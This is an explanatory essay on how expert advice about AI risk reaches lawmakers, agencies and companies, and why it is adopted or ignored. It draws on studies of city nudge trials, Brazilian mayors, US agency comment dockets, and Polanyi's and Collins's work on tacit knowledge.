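# How expert advice about AI risk reaches decision-makers, and why it is adopted or ignored

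## Who advises on AI risk, who decides, and what counts as adoption

Expert advice on AI risk is the judgement that specialists in artificial intelligence offer to people who write laws, run public agencies or manage the companies that build AI systems. Governments have taken expert advice on medicines and nuclear power for generations, but the practice is newer for AI. World leaders first asked for a shared scientific assessment at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The United Nations followed in July 2026 with the *Preliminary Report* of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

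The Bletchley request produced the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes the dangers that most of this advice concerns. People may misuse AI for fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Systems may malfunction, inventing facts or writing faulty code. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report also covers wider social effects, such as lost jobs.

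A decision-maker (a person or body with the power to act on advice, such as a legislator, a head of government, a regulator or a company executive) can seldom judge the risks of AI unaided. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot check developers' work by repeating it, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies in the United States and China develop most advanced models, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations summary of the panel's findings. Most other countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the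 newest systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. So decision-makers often have to rely on experts' judgement before the findings are settled. Some of what experts know is explicit knowledge, which they can write down and strangers can use without meeting them. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but do not, or cannot, fully write down, and which they pass on mainly by working together.

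### Advisers, decision-makers and channels

Policy advice comes from academics, lawyers, engineers, civil servants, think tanks, interested parties and sometimes the public, according to *Dealing with the challenges of legitimacy, values, and politics in policy advice* (Capano, Howlett and colleagues, 2023). Largely the same groups contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor in Montreal, and its writers include academics and staff of think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, as did civil-society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. British civil servants at the UK AI Security Institute helped to run the secretariat. Advocacy groups, which campaign for particular laws, instead work mostly in legislators' offices and the press.

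A legislator's staff usually read advice before the legislator does, and often the legislator doesn't read it at all. Heads of government can issue orders, agencies write and enforce detailed rules, and company executives decide which models to train and release. Executives also advise the government, including on rules that would bind their own companies. In autumn 2026 the heads of AI companies met at the White House and signed voluntary commitments on model testing, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* attributes the force's creation partly to pressure from company executives for stronger safeguards.

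Experts advise decision-makers through committee testimony, written comments on proposed rules, commissioned reports, private briefings, and jobs or appointments inside the institution that decides. One person may use nearly all of these routes. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, described his own path in Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025). After President Biden's executive order on AI, he worked on how the government should treat open models, whose files anyone can download. He helped arrange a private workshop with the White House and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, co-wrote a paper with 25 others from 17 organisations, and helped lead a formal comment to the government. Separately, the European Commission appointed him an independent chair in its work on putting the EU's AI Act into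 effect. Testimony and formal comments leave a public record, but a private workshop usually leaves little, which makes it harder to establish later what the advice achieved.

### The ladder of adoption

Adoption means that advice shapes what a decision-maker decides. A minister who attends a briefing, quotes a report or thanks its authors has not yet adopted the advice. Each stage between receiving advice and adopting it leaves a different kind of evidence.

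| Rung | What has happened | Where an observer might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | The advice has reached the decision-maker or their staff | Meeting logs, submissions, hearing records |
| Understood | They can restate it correctly, limits included | Their questions, speeches and internal notes |
| Believed | They treat it as a reason to act | Positions they take at some cost to themselves |
| Written into a text | A bill, order or company policy contains it | Successive drafts |
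| Put into force | Somebody has the duty, money and staff to carry it out | Budgets, hiring, enforcement |
| Survives a change of government | A successor who owes the adviser nothing keeps it | Renewals, repeals, reorganisations |

Scholars of research use have worked with such scales for decades. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) adapted one from the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky. On this scale, researchers first send their results to practitioners, who then read the work, cite it and try to adopt it. In the last two stages, the work influences a choice and is applied. The paper reports a mail survey of 3,252 Canadian social science faculty members, of whom 1,229 returned usable answers about their previous five years of research. About 29% of these respondents had not passed their results to anyone who might use them,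 while a third had reached the final stage.

That third is probably too high. A scholar could pass a rung by answering "sometimes", and the scholars were reporting what other people had done with their work. Few authors know whether a ministry understood their report. The survey is better evidence about where advice stops. The largest loss came before any practitioner had seen the research, and the next largest came between being read and being cited, where 170 of the remaining 800 dropped out. Landry and colleagues found that users' receptivity, meaning whether they found the work pertinent, credible and well timed, helped explain the climb at each of the first five rungs. Designing a project around users' needs explained none of the climb. But the measure of receptivity also came from the researchers, and someone whose work succeeded will tend to remember a receptive audience.

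On their scale, each rung rests on the one below, but real advice is less orderly. A legislator can vote for a clause that she neither understands nor believes in because a colleague asked her to. Advice can also move back down the scale. Researchers had urged governments to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute to do so in the same week as Executive Order 14110 in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived the change of government. It kept its testing role and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

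By November 2026 the US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A White House official had cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre still had a part in the administration's scheme for testing models before release, and being closer to the president may give its findings more weight. But the government was now following only half of the advice to test models and let outsiders see the results.

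### Weiss's kinds of use

Advice may reach even a high rung for reasons that would disappoint its author. In a 1979 paper, Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying how Washington officials used social research, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. Three of them matter most for AI.

The most familiar kind of research use is problem-solving, in which an official facing a defined choice lacks a piece of information, gets it from research and decides accordingly. Weiss thought this was rare and mostly settled small, narrow questions when it did happen. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists her conditions for it. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, well supported and intelligible, arrive while the decision is open, and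 not offend strong political interests. Some decisions do work this way. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of the US census, which determines each state's share of seats in the House of Representatives by formula. But the same volume puts programmes chosen on evidence at under 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

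Advice to legislatures about AI tends to fail several of Weiss's conditions. Lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate models, uses or companies, test results are uncertain, and large firms have a stake in the outcome. The conditions are easier to meet inside a company. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Each firm had one decision to make, had the authority to make it, and had commissioned the tests to inform it.

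Weiss called a slower process "enlightenment". Concepts from research gradually enter general discussion until officials see a problem differently, often without knowing where the idea came from. Officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", she wrote in 1977, a passage Conaway considers the heart of her argument. Bommasani's work on open models fits this description. He and his co-authors asked policymakers to consider "marginal risk", meaning the danger that an open model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine. Taking up that question changes which evidence is relevant, whatever the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* can hardly influence governments in any other way, since it contains no policy recommendations for them to accept or refuse.

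Weiss did not assume that the ideas that spread are sound. Ideas lose their qualifications as they spread, and she warned that the result might be "endarkenment". A possible example is the use in some laws of thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when the model is answering, which Bengio and colleagues say may weaken such thresholds.

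Where positions have hardened, officials also use research as ammunition, citing whichever study supports the choice they have already made. The political scientist William Gormley held that when officials do use science, they more often use it to reinforce an opinion than to change one, and the National Research Council agrees. An agency may also commission a study to deflect criticism or delay action. From outside, a task force with a 120-day deadline looks the same whether its sponsor wants to learn something or put off a decision. Researchers tend to resent this kind of use, but the National Research Council sees some good in it, because an official who argues from evidence makes it harder for opponents to ignore evidence, and they may have to answer with some of their own.

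### Telling influence from agreement

Weiss's account makes influence hard to prove, because citations are a poor guide to it. Research used as ammunition may be cited often and have changed nothing, while research that works through enlightenment may change a great deal without being cited. The test that matters is counterfactual. Landry and colleagues say research has served a decision directly when it led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but nobody can observe what they would have decided without the research.

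Several other things make it hard to tell whether advice influenced a decision. Decision-makers choose whom to consult, and many choose people who already think as they do, so a minister may have agreed with her adviser before receiving any advice. Almost no one decides alone, either. A sentence that one legislator took from an expert may stay in a law because three others wanted it for their own reasons. Asking the participants is of limited help, because officials probably cannot say precisely how a piece of knowledge entered their thinking, as the National Research Council notes. Advisers' accounts of their influence can be unreliable because they have careers and donors to consider, and the accounts of a law's opponents can be just as unreliable because a story about a small group of experts capturing a government attracts press coverage. These difficulties may help explain why Capano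 and colleagues find the passage of advice into decisions poorly understood, after decades of research on who gives advice and how.

Bommasani told Stanford HAI, his employer, that the work on marginal risk informed the telecommunications agency's final report and shaped an American approach to open models that continued under President Trump. The first claim is plausible, and one could check it by comparing the report with the formal comment. The continuity under Trump is weaker evidence of influence. Trump's AI Action Plan favoured open models partly to spread American technology abroad, and an administration with that aim would not have needed a paper on marginal risk to favour them. Bommasani also said that "foundation models", a term he and his colleagues coined in 2021, became central to the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament used the term in its 2023 draft, but the adopted Act refers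 to "general-purpose AI models", though it kept the idea of regulating such models as a class.

Distinctive wording is among the better clues that expert advice was used. If a statute repeats an unusual definition, a particular number or even a mistake that first appeared in one expert's submission, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. This shows where the words came from, but not whether the legislature would have acted without them. To judge that, an investigator needs to know what the decision-maker wanted beforehand. A bill that changed after a hearing, toward the witness's recommendation and away from its sponsor's public promises, is much stronger evidence of influence than one that matched the recommendation from the start. A decision that hurt the decision-maker's standing with allies or donors is also stronger evidence. Records made at the time, such as drafts and minutes,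 deserve more trust than interviews given after the outcome is known.

The most convincing evidence of whether advice has an effect would come from giving it to a random selection of similar decision-makers and comparing their choices with those of the rest. Researchers can do this with mayors or members of a large legislature, where many people face much the same choice, but not with a president deciding once whether to sign an order on frontier models.

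## How often written evidence changes decisions

Local governments provide the best measurements of how often written evidence changes a decision. For AI risk, researchers have so far mainly counted expert submissions and know much less about their effects.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that applies psychology to public services. Each trial compared a small change in how a city wrote to people, such as a plainer letter about an unpaid traffic fine, with the old version or no message. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city hoped by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

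Evidence is rarely this easy to adopt. City staff had helped design each message, lawyers and press officers had raised their objections before the trial began, the changes cost little, and the results came from the city's own residents. The behavioural scientists then gave each city a short, plain report and a presentation. Staff seem to have absorbed the results, since 14 of the 15 contacts who recalled them years later did so correctly.

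DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department involved over a year starting in March 2021, and they got an answer about all 73 trials. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had used at least one of the tested versions afterwards, even if it had since stopped. By that fairly generous standard, the cities adopted 20 of the 73, or 27%. Yet in 78% of the trials at least one new version had outperformed the comparison group, and in 45% of trials the gain was statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance.

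Whether a trial had worked made surprisingly little difference to what the city did next.

| Trials in which... | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| the new version did no better, or worse | 25% |
| it did better, but the gain was not statistically significant | 25% |
| it did better, and the gain was statistically significant | 30% |
| the effect was in the smallest third | 17% |
| the effect was in the largest third | 38% |
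| the city's contact for the trial had since left | 19% |
| the contact still worked there | 33% |
| the city had never sent such a message before | 12% |
| the city was already sending the message | 67% |

With only 73 trials, chance could explain the gap in adoption between small and large effects, and between departments that had kept their contact and those that had not. The strength of the evidence may therefore still matter somewhat. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the last two rows. In 21 trials, the city tested new wording for a letter or email it already sent, and it kept the new wording in 14. In the other 52, the message was new, and cities kept six. They dropped nearly all the rest, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

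DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. They separate the decision to send a message from the decision about what it should say. If a city mails a notice every year, it already has the staff and budget to send it, so new wording is easy to put in. A mailing set up only for a trial loses that support when the trial ends, and somebody has to decide to restore it.

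If this account is right, cities that don't adopt a new message should send nothing at all, rather than another version. DellaVigna and colleagues found this in every such case. Evidence should also matter more when a city already sends a message. Among the 21 existing messages, cities adopted nine of the ten changes with statistically significant gains and five of the eleven without. These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials respond to evidence when acting on it takes little effort.

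The price of postage can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap was about as wide for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. It also persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run don't fully explain it. But trials weren't randomly assigned to old and new messages. A department that was already writing to people about unpaid fines may have cared more about them, and the study can't fully rule that out. DellaVigna and colleagues think officials were, if anything, keener on the new messages, because those took more work to test.

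Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers, nudge unit staff and government workers, to predict them. The average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual rate, but the forecasters misjudged what drives adoption. They expected cities to adopt 13% of the changes with the smallest effects and 49% of those with the largest, but adoption rose much less with effect size than that. They expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, and the actual difference was 55 points. Government workers came closest, predicting a difference of 22 points.

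An adviser who makes the same mistake will respond to failure by gathering more evidence, but city officials thought other things would help more. DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed staff responsible for 25 trials in which the city had dropped a successful change, along with 45 officials from other cities, and asked what would help most. Both groups ranked priority from their leaders first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders near the bottom. One official said that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, and that if a manager doesn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list".

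If the effects lasted, the changes that cities kept improved outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points per trial, compared with 2.70 if they had kept everything that worked. These figures leave out the 22% of cases in which officials said they had used the idea in another message or gone on to run their own trials. Officials reported this more often when the results were statistically significant. This looks like a small instance of what Carol Weiss called enlightenment, though it relies on officials' own accounts.

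### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Every city that DellaVigna and colleagues studied had received evidence, so there was no comparison group without it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, set up such a group with the help of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In late 2016 the confederation held a convention for mayors about to start their terms. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 attending mayors from towns of between 5,000 and 100,000 people to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue.

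At the session, a local instructor explained that reminder letters increase tax payment and gave the size of the effect in several trials. Mayors saw a template letter and took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were sending some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending reminders by about 10 percentage points.

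That figure applies only to the mayors who attended, 38% of those invited. Averaged over everyone invited, the increase was about four points. The estimate for attendees is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 20 points. The municipalities reported on their own practice and may have overstated it, but tax officials' answers gave much the same result as the mayors'. The session also had no effect on whether municipalities bought supplies online, a practice it never mentioned.

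Hjort and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the research itself. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, or found the template convenient, and a plain recommendation might have worked just as well. But tax officials who had not attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters afterwards, which suggests that the findings spread within the municipality.

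In a companion experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes, and the officials gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 on average to see one. Most changed their estimates after reading it, though about a quarter did not. On average, they did not favour findings that confirmed their existing views. They gave larger studies more weight than smaller ones, but the difference was much smaller than statistical theory would justify. For example, officials gave a study in Colombia less than twice the weight of one in Jamaica, although it was about eleven times the size.

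### Why the two findings agree

The American and Brazilian figures measure different things, which is why one study seems to show that officials ignore evidence and the other that they act on it. The American 27% is the share of tested ideas that ended up in use. The Brazilian 10 points is the increase that information caused over what towns were already doing. Adding the two Brazilian figures together suggests that, even after the session, well over half of the attending mayors' towns sent no reminders. In both countries, most decision-makers who had good evidence did not act on it.

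Hjort and colleagues also did not vary the strength of the evidence, since every mayor who attended heard about the same trials. Hearing about a policy can prompt someone to adopt it, but the study does not show whether a larger or more certain effect would have prompted many more to do so.

The audience probably mattered too. Brazilian mayors hold wide powers over local policy, and those at the session had chosen to be there. In the American trials, the work fell to departmental staff, who needed someone above them to make it a priority, whereas a mayor who hears the evidence in person can do that herself.

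Inertia may also have played a role in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated what share of attending municipalities the session persuaded to take a further step. Among those already sending a letter, it persuaded about 42% to add all the features the instructor had recommended, such as a deadline and a warning about fines. The figure for towns not already sending a letter was about 3%. The 42% estimate has a wide margin of error, and a rival model, in which some towns adopted the letter and its features together, fits the data just as well. DellaVigna and colleagues also cite evidence from foreign aid that projects funded by USAID, the American aid agency, were three times as likely to spread widely if they used existing distribution channels, though those projects may also have been cheaper.

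### What commenters tell American agencies about AI

Research on written advice about AI has relied instead on the documents that US agencies publish. Before an agency makes a binding rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also issue "requests for information" while they are still exploring a subject. The proposal or request goes into a public file, called a docket, along with the replies.

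Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 40 dockets on AI from 10 federal agencies, keeping only those that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which earlier studies had found to have little influence on final rules. They used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments and checked samples by hand.

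Over half of the roughly 26,500 citations were to websites, including news stories and company blogs, and about a fifth were to research articles. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws at over three times the rate of businesses. They often speak for the same firms, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to them.

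Tran and colleagues take this as evidence against the common worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material until officials depend on them. They also describe civil society groups as honest brokers, who widen the options put to a decision-maker, and businesses as issue advocates, who argue for one option, though they concede that their data do not record which options a comment supports. The finding on volume is useful but less conclusive than it appears, because a company can describe valuable unpublished test results without citing anything. Companies can also make their case in private meetings and through lobbyists, which no docket records.

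Commenters often cited very new research. Preprints, which are papers posted online before other specialists have reviewed them, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. Once Tran and colleagues allowed for differences between organisations, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and that share will probably rise because many were recent. If agencies waited for peer review, they would have to rely on older findings about a technology that changes every few months. But agencies without their own specialists may struggle to judge whether a preprint is sound.

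Of 779 commenters, 56% also cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, nine universities and six trade associations, so this was not especially an industry habit. Self-citation can be proper, since an organisation that ran the only test of a model has to cite itself. But an official reading a long list of sources may mistake one organisation's view for a consensus.

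Tran and colleagues measured the supply of evidence but did not examine whether officials read the sources, believed them or changed anything because of them. They could not have done so for most of the dockets, because many have not led to any regulation that could be compared with the comments.

### What agencies do with comments

Studies of rules on other subjects give some idea of the effect of written comments. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) compared what agencies wrote about comments with changes to the binding text in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues, and Fan and Yao (2026) in *Who Gets Heeded?*, report that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to that text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that officials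 acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

Agencies have good legal reason to mention comments in their final rules, because courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant ones. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, explains that for decades judges treated the duty to respond as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court recast it about a decade ago as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. A mention in the final rule therefore often means only that the agency was meeting this duty. Agencies have no such duty when they issue a request for information, so they owe no response to many of the experts who write to the government about AI.

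Agencies revise their proposals heavily for their own reasons, so Love's figure does not mean that a third of cited comments changed the law. Fan and Yao studied 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, splitting each rule into separate obligations, such as deadlines or reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, but also 51.5% of the others. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Obligations that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support.

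Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. This may be partly an artefact, because Fan and Yao could use only a sample of the attached documents, where organisations tend to put their detailed arguments. Still, obligations are revised so often that a match between a comment and a revision is weak evidence by itself that the comment caused the revision. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports an even higher rate of change, though Fan and Yao point out that his method of matching texts can mistake a reworded obligation for a lost one.

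Love's measure can also understate influence. An expert who supports a proposal and gives the agency data to defend it against industry objections succeeds when the text stays the same. Other researchers have found agencies more responsive. In *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change of policy. Tran and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than other groups.

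In a survey by Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne (2024), also reported by Tran and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The city officials ranked stronger evidence near the bottom of their needs, but they were explaining why nothing had happened after a successful trial, whereas the regulators were comparing comments with one another. Good data may well be the best thing to put in a comment even if most comments change nothing.

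Kinnard (2026) found a similar preference at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. Between 2010 and 2022, the agency responded more to members of Congress who sent better comments than to members with more power, such as committee chairs. But Kinnard measured response by whether the final rule cited the comment, and if Love is right, citation is a poor sign of influence.

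Written comments can't influence a rule if the agency doesn't ask for them. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that six science agencies issued about 600 final rules in the first six months of President Trump's second term, 182 of them without a comment period. Minovi and Choiniere work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's changes to these rules. Agencies can legally skip the comment period in some circumstances, so the count does not show how many of the 182 rules broke the law.

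### From reminder letters to unprecedented harms

The 27% from American cities does not predict how often advice about AI will change decisions. It could be too high, because a reminder letter is cheap and nobody campaigns against it, whereas a rule on frontier models costs powerful companies money. DellaVigna and colleagues expect political barriers and costs to be greater in other settings. The figure could also be too low. Cities fail to adopt reminder letters partly because no one senior cares about them, whereas presidents and prime ministers have taken a personal interest in AI.

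Inertia, the mechanism behind the figure, seems more likely to apply to AI advice than the figure itself. If it works in the same way, governments and companies will more readily accept advice that changes something they already do than advice that requires something new. For example, a developer that tests every model before release can add another test, whereas a licensing system for new models needs a new law, budget and staff. High-level attention can overcome inertia for a time, as it did with the US AI Safety Institute, but the institute's later troubles suggest that keeping a new body going is harder. One case can't confirm the theory, and a change of president would have hurt many older programmes too.

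DellaVigna and colleagues describe an official's conclusion as a weighted average of what she believed beforehand and what the trial found. The weight on the trial is the variance of her prior beliefs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the trial's result. An official who is sure of her prior beliefs, or who is shown a noisy trial, will therefore barely change her mind. When they fitted this model to the cities they studied, the weight on the evidence was 0.13 for the median trial. The estimate is rough, but that is a low weight for well-run experiments on thousands of residents.

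Nobody can run a trial on a harm that has never happened, such as a loss of control over an advanced AI system. Experts can offer laboratory tests, partly similar incidents, and arguments about how the harm might unfold. In the model, evidence this noisy gets almost no weight, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the official already believed. Experts also disagree about these risks, whereas the Brazilian officials who accepted surprising results about early childhood programmes were reading single, clear findings on a subject without opposing camps.

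Environmental rules are a closer comparison to AI than tax letters are, since industries fight over them and some of the harms are uncertain. Written comments on these rules seem to affect details and wording more than the basic policy. Fan and Yao found that when organisations supplied most of the comments, the EPA was more likely to refine an obligation than to change its substance, though this pattern was also unclear within individual rulemakings. On AI, the equivalent would be an expert's submission that corrects a definition in a bill without affecting whether the bill passes.

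Advice on preventing rare harms produces little evidence that it worked, even when it did. A city that tests a better letter about unpaid fines can count the payments within three months. But if a government requires safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks and no attack follows, it cannot easily tell whether the safeguards prevented one or no one was going to attack. The companies that pay for the safeguards can then cite the lack of attacks as a reason to repeal them.

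## What experts know that their reports leave out

The research on reminder letters and public comments covers advice that somebody has put into words. Experts also know many things that they leave out of their reports, and officials often want to know these things, such as which result to worry about, how sure the author is, and what she would do in their place. Experts leave some of this out only because they didn't think to mention it, but some is much harder to write down.

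### Why experts cannot always explain themselves

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of this in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which starts from the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be entirely wrong about how she does it. Polanyi argued that we rely on some things in order to attend to others. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while he watches the ball, and misses if he looks at the bat. Similarly, an expert relies on the details while attending to the whole, so she is badly placed to list those details.

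Recognition also relies on knowledge that is hard to write down. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until they had learned to apply it with patients.

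Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones. An expert may likewise be sincere but mistaken about the reasons for her judgement. For example, someone who has read thousands of an AI model's answers may suspect that a test score is too high before she can say why. Her report will give the score and whatever reasons she found afterwards, which may not be what made her suspicious.

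Polanyi argued that even a plain written statement depends on tacit knowledge, because readers have to understand it for themselves. A minister and an engineer who both read that a model "showed no dangerous capability" will understand it differently. But Polanyi accepted that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit. Motion studies, for example, help train beginners by breaking a skilled movement into its parts, though beginners still have to discover the knack of putting the parts together.

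### Secrets, skills and shared judgement

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it needs to be. He began in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which he found was more like learning a language than collecting information. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them, but they differ in whether anyone could write them down.

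Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what others need to hear. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this sort, and AI testing probably involves a lot of it too. When testers report that a model failed at a dangerous task, the meaning of that result depends on how hard they tried to make the model succeed. A team that spent an afternoon on it may not mention this because everyone in the office knows. A company may also leave out a result for commercial reasons. An official can get this knowledge by asking, if she knows what to ask and the expert is free to answer.

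Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks scientists could in principle describe it. AI researchers work mostly at keyboards, so it has little to do with how they judge a model, but it matters for one of the main risks. A model might explain every step of growing a dangerous microbe to a novice who still lacks the manual skill to do it. Judging how much protection that gives takes people who have trained beginners in a laboratory, because a test that only scores written answers can't measure manual skill.

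Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins thinks no method we now know of could put it into writing. His best example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who had claimed since around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking physicists what they thought of the paper and finding that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that physicists treated it as a "non-paper". Nothing in the text showed this. To an outsider it looked like work that might win a Nobel Prize, and in 2015 it still passed a preprint server's automatic screening.

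Specialists use the same kind of judgement to decide whether to trust an AI test result. They know which benchmarks have leaked into training data and which groups tend to overclaim, but little of this appears in the papers. Tran and colleagues found that preprints made up about two-fifths of the citations to research articles in comments to American agencies on AI. An official with no contacts in the field cannot easily tell which of these preprints specialists have decided to ignore. But specialists can be wrong too. Ignoring papers without reading them saves time, but specialists who do this will eventually miss a correct result.

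### Learning to talk like a specialist

Even if this knowledge comes only from living among specialists, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think an official can acquire it without becoming an AI researcher. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) separates the language of a specialism from its practice. A group needs both to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding from the group's talk alone. Collins and Evans call the result interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do its work. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise.

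Collins is his own main example. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, though he couldn't do the calculations or help build the apparatus. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a real specialist, and nine others in the field received both sets of answers with the identities disguised. Seven of them could not tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

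He repeated the exercise in 2015, with eight questions and a maximum score of 32. This time people outside the field also answered the questions and marked the answers.

| Who answered | Mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Mark from two ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
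| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Physicists from a neighbouring specialism did barely better than social scientists, so a general scientific education was little help. The right-hand column is more worrying for governments, because markers from outside the field gave everyone about the same score, and most decision-makers are also outsiders when they choose between AI experts. The samples are tiny, though, and Collins was testing himself in a field he had followed since 1972.

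Collins thought the second test flattered him, because he had been attending only about one meeting a year. He marked the physicists down on one question about underground detectors, then learned that his own answer was ten years out of date. He felt the loss of contacts more. When the physicists picked up an important signal in September 2015, he saved their emails from the first two days. He roughly knew 20 of the 45 people who wrote them, but a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could not tell how seriously to take the people he didn't know. AI changes faster than gravitational-wave physics, so an official who learned about AI two years ago and then moved on may be worse off than one who knows she is ignorant.

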